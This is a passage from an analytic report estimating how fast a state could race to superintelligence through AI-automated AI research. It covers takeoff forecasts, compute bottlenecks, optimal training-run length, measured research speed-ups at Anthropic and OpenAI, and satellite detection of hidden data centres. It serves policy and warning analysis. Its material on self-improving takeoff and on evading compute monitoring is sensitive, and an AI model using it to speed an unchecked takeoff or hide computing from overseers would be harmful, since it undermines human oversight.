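*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, focuses on research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. The model simulates three stages. First, AI takes over all of a developer's coding, which speeds up experiments. Its research taste then improves until it matches that of the best human researcher, and the developer no longer needs human researchers. In the last stage, the AI improves itself, and the main outcome is how long it takes to reach superintelligence.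 The model defines superintelligence as a lead over the best humans, at virtually all mental tasks, that is twice as large as the best humans' lead over the median professional.

Whether the last stage accelerates depends on three estimates: how much more valuable a top researcher's experiments are than a median researcher's, how quickly AI's research taste improves, and how fast ideas get harder to find. In the median case, with improvements in taste alone, each doubling of AI's boost to research takes 20% longer than the previous one, which is close to the table's bottom row. But the uncertainty is large: in 38% of simulations the doublings get faster, and in 17% each takes less than about 70% as long as the last, similar to the top row. The simulated developer also keeps adding chips, so even runs in which better taste alone wouldn't make the doublings faster can reach superintelligence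 fairly soon.

When the model is run with the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, superintelligence arrives within a year of coding being automated in 26% of runs and within three years in 43%. Lifland's own forecasts are higher, at 30% and 60%, mostly because he accounts for things the model leaves out. These include the automation of chip design and manufacture, and the possibility that a developer with abundant AI labour would turn to research that needs fewer chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster in the group, trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on dates, and suspects that disagreements about how to model takeoff matter more than the value of any parameter.

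*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), a revision from eight months later, partly supports that suspicion. Its model now simulates the training run that a developer needs before it can benefit from new software, and very fast takeoffs are now less likely. All three also updated their estimates of research taste, and now think the experiments a top researcher chooses are worth roughly four times those a median researcher chooses. They differ more on how quickly AI's taste improves, with median estimates of 2.3 for Lifland, 2.69 for Halstead and 3 for Kokotajlo on the model's scale.

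Halstead then adjusted the results by hand in both directions. He gave each simulated takeoff a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, to allow for steps that more AI labour cannot speed up. He also capped the length at two, five or ten years, or not at all, with equal probability, to allow for faster chip production. The minimum removes a quarter of takeoffs shorter than six months. This is a large change to the part of the distribution that matters most for warning, and it is based on one forecaster's judgement that research involves steps the equations leave out.

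### An earlier date is not a faster takeoff

Forecasters now expect AI to automate its own research much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that AI will probably be able to replace even the best human AI researchers in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, gave only a 50% chance that it would happen before 2029. The METR report was the biggest reason for the change. They infer from it that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive model had assigned that figure less than a 4% chance.

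Most of their methods extend a recent trend to the point where AI can do all the research. Extending the improvement in research taste gives July or September 2027, while extending developers' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. Another method keeps only the runs of their full model that match the 1.7 figure, which gives a median date of February 2027. The median is later if the runs must also match a much smaller speed-up in May 2026.

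None of these dates measures how long a dash would last. If research automation arrives in 2027 instead of 2031, governments will have four fewer years to prepare. But if the dash starts with automation and the takeoff is equally long, the time available to stop it is the same, so a rival that needs six weeks to respond would be no worse off.

The update provides only indirect evidence about speed. Its forecasters give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually all mental tasks before 2028. If fully automated research arrives no earlier than January 2027, their forecasts imply at least the same chance that AI goes from automating research to outdoing experts in less than a year. If automation came in September 2027, that step would have to take less than four months to meet the 2028 deadline. This endpoint is easier to reach than superintelligence, but once a state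 has such a system, it might already be too late for disruption to help.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reaches a similar timescale with a simpler method. A naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration METR measured keeps compounding. Davidson's toy model, which the November update also used, gives about a year too if software alone can sustain the acceleration. Both results assume a strong feedback loop, so they don't add much evidence that the loop is strong.

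Takeoff may still be faster if it comes earlier. Among the runs of the 2025 AI Futures model in which AI surpasses human coders in 2027, 35% have doublings that shorten at least as sharply as in the top row of the earlier table, twice the share among all runs. The parameters that make AI more useful before automation also make it more useful afterward. Kokotajlo wasn't convinced, since a later takeoff would begin with far more chips and might therefore be faster.

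### The compute bottleneck

All these estimates depend on how useful extra AI researchers would be without extra chips. Testing an idea in AI usually means training a model, and a million brilliant researchers sharing one small data centre would spend most of their time waiting for computing time. But better researchers can design experiments more carefully, drop bad ideas sooner and learn more from small tests.

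Economists measure how easily labour can replace computing with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce chips, but if it is below 1, the supply of chips limits progress no matter how much labour is added. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries in that period, and if laboratories respond by using far more computing per employee, computing and labour are probably good substitutes.

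That method gave a σ of 2.58. But the largest models also grew enormously, so an experiment near the frontier needed more and more computing. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing, the cost of each experiment had risen faster than the cost of staff, and the estimate fell to −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero means that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

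The table shows the gap between the estimates as a difference in research output. It multiplies the amount of labour while holding chips fixed, on the assumption that the two have equal weight at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (raw computing) | 4.6 times | 35 times |
| 0.5 (illustrative middle case) | 1.8 times | 2 times |
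| 0 (near-frontier experiments) | unchanged | unchanged |

The data are too limited to determine which of these is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and the staff counts don't separate researchers from other employees. Lacking better data, Whitfill and Wu also assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every laboratory in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so they warn that the lower estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

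How fast AI could improve itself depends heavily on whether experiments have to be near the frontier in scale. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that developers made around half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with computing capacity of less than eight H100s. A state making a dash could run a great many experiments of that size. But people in the industry report that many ideas that work in small tests do poorly in large ones, and some of the most important innovations bring different benefits at different scales. Whitfill and Wu treat the ability to predict large results from small experiments as constant, but if AI became better at this than people, the need for large experiments would be less of a bottleneck.

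Davidson sees the events of 2026 as evidence against the most extreme version of the objection, that extra labour is useless without more chips. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed, and METR thinks this was mostly because of AI, while growth in training compute did not speed up. Davidson finds a more moderate version more plausible, that chips cap progress at several times today's pace, and a doubling doesn't test that. He also thinks much algorithmic progress may depend on methods that only work at larger scales, in which case a project with a fixed stock of chips would be held back.

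Even if the speed of AI progress is capped, a dash could be too short for a rival to stop. Suppose a decisive capability is three years away at today's pace. If chips limit progress to three times that pace, the dash takes twelve months. At six times it takes six months, and at twelve times it takes three. In all three cases, the cap would rule out an intelligence explosion in the economists' sense. The argument over whether progress would accelerate indefinitely, which takes up much of this literature, is therefore only partly relevant to deterrence. A rival also needs to know how high the cap is. An estimate of "several times today's pace" is too imprecise, because it covers both a dash the rival would probably stop and one it probably wouldn't.

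Human work could be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates software gains that let the same chips run more AI researchers from gains that let AI do tasks only people could do before. In its model, research tasks depend on one another, so extra copies of an AI that can do most of the tasks soon add little because people must still do the rest. The model excludes shortages of computing power for training and experiments, which would slow progress further.

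### What the forecasts imply for dash length

Estimating the length of a dash from a takeoff forecast requires choosing where the dash starts and ends. An older model by Davidson, published by Open Philanthropy, gave a median of three years for AI to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. Almost any rival could act within three years, but a state would be unlikely to begin a crash programme when AI could do only a fifth of those tasks.

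The AI Futures model's interval from automated coding to superintelligence is a better match. Its published results cover periods of one year and three years. The figures below for shorter periods are rough because they come from fitting a lognormal curve, a standard shape for durations, through those two points.

| Time from automated coding to superintelligence | Model with Lifland's parameters | Lifland's adjusted forecast |
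|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 11% (fitted) | 7% (fitted) |
| Under 6 months | 17% (fitted) | 16% (fitted) |
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Under 3 years | 43% | 60% |

The rival from the earlier examples, with a mean detection delay of six months and a response time of six weeks, fails to stop the dash about 18% of the time, averaged over either column. Most of those failures come from takeoffs shorter than a year, so the failure rate hardly depends on whether slow takeoffs last three years or ten. A state considering a dash that expected an 82% chance of being stopped would hold back only if its gain from succeeding were less than about four and a half times its loss from being stopped.

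These columns probably overstate the share of very short takeoffs because they predate the simulated training runs. In other respects, they understate the danger. The dash might begin when AI takes over all of research instead of just the coding, and for a rival's purposes it might end well before superintelligence. The November evidence also suggests a stronger loop than the one behind these figures.

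Davidson and Houlden's result is harder to convert into the length of a dash, because it covers how much progress could fit into a year but not how much a dash requires. The chance of a dash shorter than a year is about 60% if a decisive capability requires three years of progress at the normal pace, and about 20% if it requires ten. A dash shorter than three months must be less likely in both cases. Fitting three years of progress into three months requires averaging twelve times the normal pace, which a moderate chip shortage could prevent.

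Cunningham and colleagues also raise the possibility that AI could rapidly become better at improving AI algorithms without improving nearly as much at engineering, strategy or anything else that gives one state power over another. This would lengthen a dash, and a rival would have considerably longer to respond even though the takeoff in research was real.

### The numbers behind the forecasts

The inputs that matter most for short dashes are among the least well measured. Software efficiency has the longest record, but it is usually measured by how little compute a developer needs to reproduce an old model, and gains on models of that size may not carry over to the largest ones. This measure also misses abilities that no earlier model had. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* estimated how fast research taste improves from how quickly AI had passed from poor to excellent human performance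 on other measures. Forecasters have since used early results from direct tests of taste, and their estimates still differ by almost a third.

Estimates of how much AI already helps with AI development come largely from surveys of developers' own staff. The AI Futures Project expects that employees overestimate this help. A constant exaggeration would have little effect on a forecast that depends on the growth rate, but an exaggeration that grew with enthusiasm for the tools would make the self-improvement loop look stronger than it is.

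Estimates of the elasticity of substitution are even less reliable, because two reasonable readings of the same spending data lead to opposite conclusions. According to Scher, no one has publicly established how much chips limit frontier research. The limit on how efficient software can become has not been measured directly, but it has little effect on whether progress is fast in the first few months.

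Developers could narrow much of this uncertainty by publishing internal data. Cunningham and colleagues would most like companies to publish how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the laboratory, how research spending divides among people, data, experiments and running AI systems as researchers, and what share of technical advances AI produces. METR has seen some internal evidence of this kind at Anthropic and reported, without much confidence, no sign of significant bottlenecks over the following twelve months. Anthropic redacted its analysis of several bottlenecks from the public version. A foreign government estimating how much warning it would have therefore lacks some of the evidence it most needs.

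## Measurements of training runs and research speed

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their research AI now does, and Anthropic let METR examine its internal data. Estimates of how long training runs last were available before then.

### How long a run lasts

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that leading language models' training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Its sample was 38 models, each among the five largest by computing when released. On this trend, training time reaches 8.6 months around May 2027, with a 90% range of August 2025 to September 2029. The same fitted trend gives roughly four and a half months for mid-2025 and seven and a half for the end of 2026, though these are not timings of particular runs. The mid-2025 estimate is longer than the three months that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill used in 2025.

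Epoch gives one duration per model and doesn't divide it between pre-training, later stages and testing. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the second stage of training as reinforcement learning, which teaches a pre-trained model to write code, solve science problems and behave as a useful assistant. A developer can repeat this stage on a model it already has. A state that starts its dash with a strong pre-trained model may therefore already have done months of the work, and the trend above would overstate how long it still needs.

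A company normally tests a model before selling it, which lengthens the commercial schedule. A state in a hurry could skip that testing and use the model for research the day its training ended.

### The wait before release

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published charts of the company's models going back to 2023. The charts include three internal models dated August, September and November 2026, none of which Anthropic had released by 5 December, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). The August model had therefore gone unreleased for more than three months. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best model on sale. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published a similar chart two weeks earlier, which also ended with an unreleased November model.

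Three months is a minimum for one model at one company, and a company may never release some of its models. But a rival that relied on public releases could miss a three-month dash entirely. The dates also suggest that training runs overlap, since three new models in about four months would otherwise require very short runs. If runs do overlap, sabotaging one might leave the next intact.

Disclosure can lag even when a developer cooperates. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, but it published this finding 16 weeks later, on 5 November. A foreign government with no source inside the company would have lost those 16 weeks of warning, and a covert project would not publish a review.

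### The longest run worth starting

Developers have an economic reason not to let training runs go on for years. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) considers a developer that wants the best possible model by a fixed deadline. If it starts later, it has less time to compute, but each day of the run achieves more because it can buy better chips, use better algorithms and perhaps spend more money.

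Let the combined value of those improvements grow at a continuous rate g per year. If the deadline is D and the run lasts T years, it starts at D − T, and

useful computing ∝ T × e^(g(D − T))

A longer run raises the first factor and lowers the second. Differentiating with respect to T and setting the result to zero gives 1 − gT = 0, so

T = 1/g = 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I)

where g_H is the growth rate of computing per dollar, g_S that of algorithmic efficiency and g_I that of spending. Yearly multiples have to enter as natural logarithms, so algorithms that become three times as efficient each year contribute ln 3, or about 1.10.

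In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Dan Parshall calculates that the longest run worth starting at today's rates of 1.37, 3 and 3.5 times a year is about four and a half months. The natural logarithms of those rates sum to 0.31 + 1.10 + 1.25 = 2.67. Under a treaty that slowed the three rates to 6%, 50% and 3% a year, the sum would fall to 0.49 and the longest run worth starting would be about 740 days. The table adds the original 2022 case and two variations calculated with the same formula.

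| Case | Hardware value, per year | Algorithms, per year | Spending, per year | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 1.32× | 1.72× | 2.8× | 6.5 months |
| Today's rates | 1.37× | 3× | 3.5× | 4.5 months |
| Today's rates, ignoring spending growth | 1.37× | 3× | – | 8.5 months |
| Today's rates, with algorithms improving twice as fast | 1.37× | 9× | 3.5× | 3.2 months |
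| Treaty | 1.06× | 1.5× | 1.03× | 24 months |

The third row applies if a developer can add newly bought chips mid-run, because it then has no reason to wait for a larger budget. Epoch AI thinks this is possible with some engineering effort, and its 8.6-month limit comes from nearly the same inputs as the third row. Adding chips mid-run may also explain why the trend in training times can exceed four and a half months.

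These figures are upper limits on how long a training run should last, not forecasts of how long one will last. A developer that already has enough chips to reach its target in six weeks gains nothing by taking four months. Sevilla and colleagues add that uncertainty about future progress favours shorter runs, and that a developer renting a small part of a large pool of chips does best to wait and then train briefly on many of them. A state that moved chips from ordinary services to a dash would be in a similar position to that renter.

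A run shorter than the ceiling also sacrifices little useful computing. At today's rates, a run half as long that meets the same deadline delivers 82% as much as one at the ceiling, because it starts later with better methods. A run twice as long delivers only 74%. So even a state that accepts the model's logic could choose a run of about ten weeks.

Developers may not choose run lengths this way. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* compared the 2022 ceilings with past runs. The runs were consistent with every ceiling except the shortest, but the data did not support the underlying account of how researchers decide how long to train. The formula is still useful for predicting whether runs should get longer or shorter. Faster algorithmic progress shortens the runs worth starting, and a treaty that slows progress makes long runs worthwhile again.

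A treaty violator could still shorten the run by using more chips. Parshall calculates that performing 10²⁷ operations in 740 days would take about 20,000 H100s. On the same assumptions, finishing in four and a half months would take about 107,000, and a cluster of that size would be much harder to hide.

### Frontier models from smaller runs

In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a colleague of Kaplan's clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter on that post pointed out that the largest models could have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of them.

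On Parshall's assumptions about chip speed and utilisation, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 15 days on 100,000 H100s and nearly five months on 10,000. A site with 10,000 H100s is near the limit of what satellites can reliably find, and it could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in about two weeks.

A monitoring system that watched only for single runs above 10²⁶ operations would therefore have missed most of that year's Claude models. IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish made a similar point about regulation. Anthropic once described 10²⁶ as a starting point for rules on large developers, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵. A lower threshold makes inspection harder. Parshall's estimate of fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year is for a hidden run of 10²⁶ operations, and it rises to about 24,000 for a run of 10²⁵.

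backslashN takes the disclosure as very bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. That seems right for agreements built around the size of a single run. It is less clear for a dash, because the final run is only part of the computing involved. The state also has to run experiments and thousands of copies of its AI researchers, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A rival that could estimate a project's total computing would have better evidence than one waiting for a single enormous run.

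### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

The best outside evidence on research speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held some 15 interviews, and reviewed data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

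METR measured progress mainly with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR settled on "around twice" and would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

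How much of this is due to AI is a separate and less certain judgement. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues get their figure of 1.7 from this guess, by adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to 1. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

Capabilities can jump without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines the jump that came with another Anthropic model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research but would not publish the details. This makes it harder for a rival to estimate dash length, because one good idea from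 a human team could shorten a dash even if the self-improvement loop were weak.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. The redactions covered intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The company also withdrew a planned check of how it divides computing between capabilities and safety work, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

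*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public August risk report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version added that exceeding 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The difference between the two versions matters because, as Cotra explains, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much, and the company must also find it plausible that AI is the cause. Cotra judged in early November that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in its amended securities filing that it had met the threshold based on the progress it expected, not the progress it had observed.

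### Claude's share of the work

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings. If they count too much work as led by Claude, the estimates will be too high, but the increase would be hard to explain that way unless the overcounting had also grown. Growth this fast can't continue for long, since two more doublings would take the share past 100%.

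Research progress does not necessarily speed up in proportion to the share of the work that AI does. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) inferred that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, using standard economic assumptions and supposing that the code was as good as before and no more verbose. Others at METR disagree. Even on Kwa's estimate, research output grew much less than code output, because researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for them and interpret them.

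Staff surveys seem to be weaker evidence than any of these. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the model in question posed very little risk from automated research, but it relied mostly on other evidence.

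### Success rates at OpenAI

OpenAI's narrower measure is how often its agents finish research tasks without help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, reported a rate of 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied greatly by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing complex code for running models.

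These are OpenAI's estimates of its own work, and they cover only tasks that people chose to give to agents. Researchers probably keep the tasks they expect an agent to fail, which would make the rates higher than for research as a whole. They may also hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, which would make the rates understate the improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) does report that agents were taking on more complex work.

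Succeeding at single tasks is also easier than running a whole project alone. An agent that succeeds 46% of the time would get through five such tasks in a row about 2% of the time, if each depended on the last and nobody corrected its mistakes. If it could reliably tell when it had failed and try each task once more, the figure would rise to about 18%. Autonomous research therefore depends heavily on an agent's ability to check its own work, which the headline success rates do not measure.

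In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. It expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its counts of code and experiments, because research has many other potential bottlenecks. People at the company still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

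### From today's pace to a full recursion

If a decisive capability needed three years of progress at the pace of 2024 and 2025, it would take about 19 months at 1.9 times that pace. The rival from the earlier examples, with a mean detection delay of six months and a six-week response, would stop such a dash about 95% of the time. At METR's upper figure of three times the 2024 and 2025 pace, it would stop the dash about 83% of the time. So if progress sped up no further, a rival with ordinary intelligence services and a functioning government would usually have time to act.

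That calculation could err in either direction. A state making a dash could move faster by taking chips away from customers and other research, which METR did not report Anthropic doing. But a dash confined to existing chips could also be slower, because METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, and a growing supply may still help. Some algorithms pay off mainly in larger runs, but this may matter less. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that it would slow a software-only takeoff only slightly.

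It is more uncertain how fast research would go once people no longer take part in it. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". If AI did its share of the research instantly, the research could go at most twice as fast if people still had to do half of it, ten times as fast if they had to do a tenth, and a hundred times as fast if they had to do a hundredth, unless chips ran short first. Most of the possible speed-up therefore comes at the very end of automation, a stage none of these companies has reached. Two developers with the same speed-up today could end up with very different recursions, depending on how hard the last human tasks are to automate and how much the work needs new experiments.

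The available tests are also becoming less useful. Anthropic's models already score near the maximum on many of its tests, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Better tests would help show how close a developer is to full automation. But to measure the speed of a full recursion, a developer would have to let AI do all the research for a while, and a rival might reasonably treat that as the start of a dash.

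## Finding hidden data centres from imagery and supply records

A foreign government can't easily learn how much of a laboratory's research is done by AI, but it can photograph the building where the AI runs. A state that doesn't already have enough chips running has to build data centres before it can dash, and large ones usually go up in plain view. The amount of warning depends on how soon after construction begins a foreign analyst recognises the site.

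### From cleared land to a capacity estimate

Low-resolution satellite images are available about every three days, weather permitting, while high-resolution ones are sporadic, according to Epoch AI, which tracks large AI data centres. The free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels ten metres across, enough to show cleared land or a new building, but analysts need pixels of about 30 centimetres to count the fans on a cooling unit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* prices recent high-resolution images at hundreds to several thousand dollars each. That soon adds up for a private group watching a hundred sites, while a government with its own satellites can look more often.

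Early construction looks much the same whatever the building is for. The Federation's study lists the visible stages as clearing, laying out the halls, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, cooling and power equipment, and commissioning. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Most of this equipment arrives late in construction, but analysts can sometimes identify a data centre sooner if they know how a company designs its buildings. Epoch recognised new Amazon buildings in Mississippi because they resembled one it had already identified in Indiana.

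The Federation's study traces these stages at the Ajman data centre in the United Arab Emirates. An image from 3 May 2024 shows two fenced yards and some storage units. When the owner, Khazna, announced the project on 15 October, the perimeter and disturbed ground were visible. Work had been under way for more than five months by then, but nobody could have identified the site as a data centre from the May image without already knowing what it was. Khazna's statements about its progress were unreliable. In April 2025 it said the steel structures were complete, but images from that month showed unfinished foundations. It first promised to open by the third quarter of 2025 and later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026. A rival that believed the first date would have expected the site to be running more than a year too early.

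Once the cooling equipment is in place, analysts can estimate how much computing it serves. Epoch uses the formula

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

where IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources such as lighting. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Where Epoch had some other figure to compare, its estimates came to between 77% and 118% of it. That flatters the method a little, because Epoch had tuned the model on the same data. It expects any given estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time. Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. Epoch first took the condensers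 at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and calculated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for the building.

Estimating computing capacity from power also requires a guess about the chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the campus has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts of IT power and forecasts 904,000 on 395 megawatts for late 2028, which would be 2.7 times as much computing per megawatt. Some of the growth will show up as new cooling equipment, but newer chips could also replace old ones in the same hall with little visible change outside. An estimate based on cooling equipment can therefore become badly out of date even when the imagery looks the same.

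Analysts also have to judge when a site starts running. Epoch assumes by default that this happens 150 days after the roof is finished, unless cooling or power equipment is still missing. It inferred that the first building at Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia was running because an image showed coloured smears, which moving fans produce. For other buildings, it used water vapour and parked cars as evidence. Heat may become a better guide. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth* points to HotSat-2, a commercial thermal satellite launched in March 2026, which can resolve details as small as 3.5 metres and could probably show the warmth of data halls and chillers.

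There is little evidence on how long the analysis itself takes. Defense One (2021) describes a nuclear case where researchers associated with CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, studied a new assembly hall in Iran. They used software to count vehicles in 84 satellite images and dated the start of construction to between 30 August and 14 September 2020. They published this about nine months later, even though they already knew where to look. An intelligence agency would surely work faster than academics writing for a journal, but public sources don't show by how much. The 6 November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* used no satellite images more recent than 20 August, eleven weeks earlier.

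Waiting for construction to become recognisable as a data centre, and for an analyst to look at the images, delays detection far more than the gap between satellite passes. That gap is a few days, which hardly matters for a site that takes a year or more to build.

### How construction adds warning

The Federation's study gives 18 to 30 months as the usual time from concept to commissioning. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports that the shell alone takes 18 to 24 months in most American markets, and that the average wait for electrical power is four years. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), which draws on weekly satellite monitoring of 138 American projects, found that timelines had shortened by five months for projects that break ground. For the largest sites, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives 1 to 3.6 years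 from the start of construction to a gigawatt of power. The one-year figure was a company projection for xAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

These times overstate the warning if a state can use part of a site before the rest is finished. At Horinger, workers began clearing land on 8 October 2023. The first building was running by 11 June 2025, 20 months later, with about 19,000 H100-equivalents. The campus reached 41,000 by May 2026 and 81,000 by August. A rival that counted the campus only once it was complete would have ignored the first building for more than a year. On the assumptions used earlier, that building's chips could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about eleven weeks.

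Converting an existing building gives much less notice. xAI fitted its first Colossus data centre into a former Electrolux factory in Memphis in 122 days, according to company figures reproduced by the investment firm BOND. xAI says it had been told to expect 24 months. A conversion needs no land clearing or new roof, so the first distinctive sign is likely to be the cooling and power equipment. If this equipment appeared halfway through the work and analysts took a month to recognise it, the rival would have a month before the machines started, or four months before the end of a three-month dash. Four months is still longer than a six-week response would take, but missing or misreading one image could use up most of the margin.

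However the state builds the data centre, its rival gets only strategic warning, because the site doesn't show whether the owner intends to run a chatbot or attempt a capability dash.

### What open-source trackers have found

Epoch AI launched its public database, the Frontier Data Centers Hub, in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or 15% of the world total at the time. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports 86 sites and 44% of the world total by September 2026, and the estimate for 3 December was 46%. A more recent Epoch count has 99 sites with a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts. Coverage tripled within a year, so the starting figure was probably low more because Epoch had done limited searching than because the sites were well hidden. However, the December estimate has a 90% range of 30% to 79%, so the share of the world's computing that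 Epoch has located is quite uncertain.

Epoch usually learns of a site from news reports, company announcements, social media or other databases, then uses images to confirm the location and follow the work, so this coverage doesn't show how often it would detect a secret site. The *New York Times* first alerted it to the Mississippi buildings. It has also found some sites by accident, including Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio that it noticed while looking for one of Meta's. Epoch leaves out most sites that opened before 2024, and its search favours large ones. Epoch says in *Largest AI Data Center* that it expects to have captured most of the record-holding facilities from 2024 to 2028, which seems plausible because projects of that size attract a lot of publicity.

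Epoch acknowledges gaps in its coverage. Data centres below 100 megawatts are less likely to attract attention, but together they could hold a significant amount of computing power. Amazon's standard building has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Even when Epoch has measured a site well, it may not know which company is using it, because rental agreements are often secret.

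The Federation's study similarly recommends satellites for following construction but considers them poorly suited to finding unknown data centres. Its author had worked on Epoch's project, so the two sources are not fully independent. The study also describes how monitoring a known site can expose an undeclared change. By April 2025, photographs from a commissioned flight over the Memphis factory showed 35 gas turbines, although the permits offered to xAI covered only 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints.

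Neither project offers a good measure of how long outsiders take to identify a site after ground-breaking. Their timelines give the dates of construction stages, which analysts can reconstruct later from archived images, but not the date anyone first noticed the site. Epoch published a report on Horinger 37 months after land clearing began, but that gap is a poor guide to detection delay because an official ceremony had marked the start of work, and a reader of the local news could have known about it at once.

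### The United States and China

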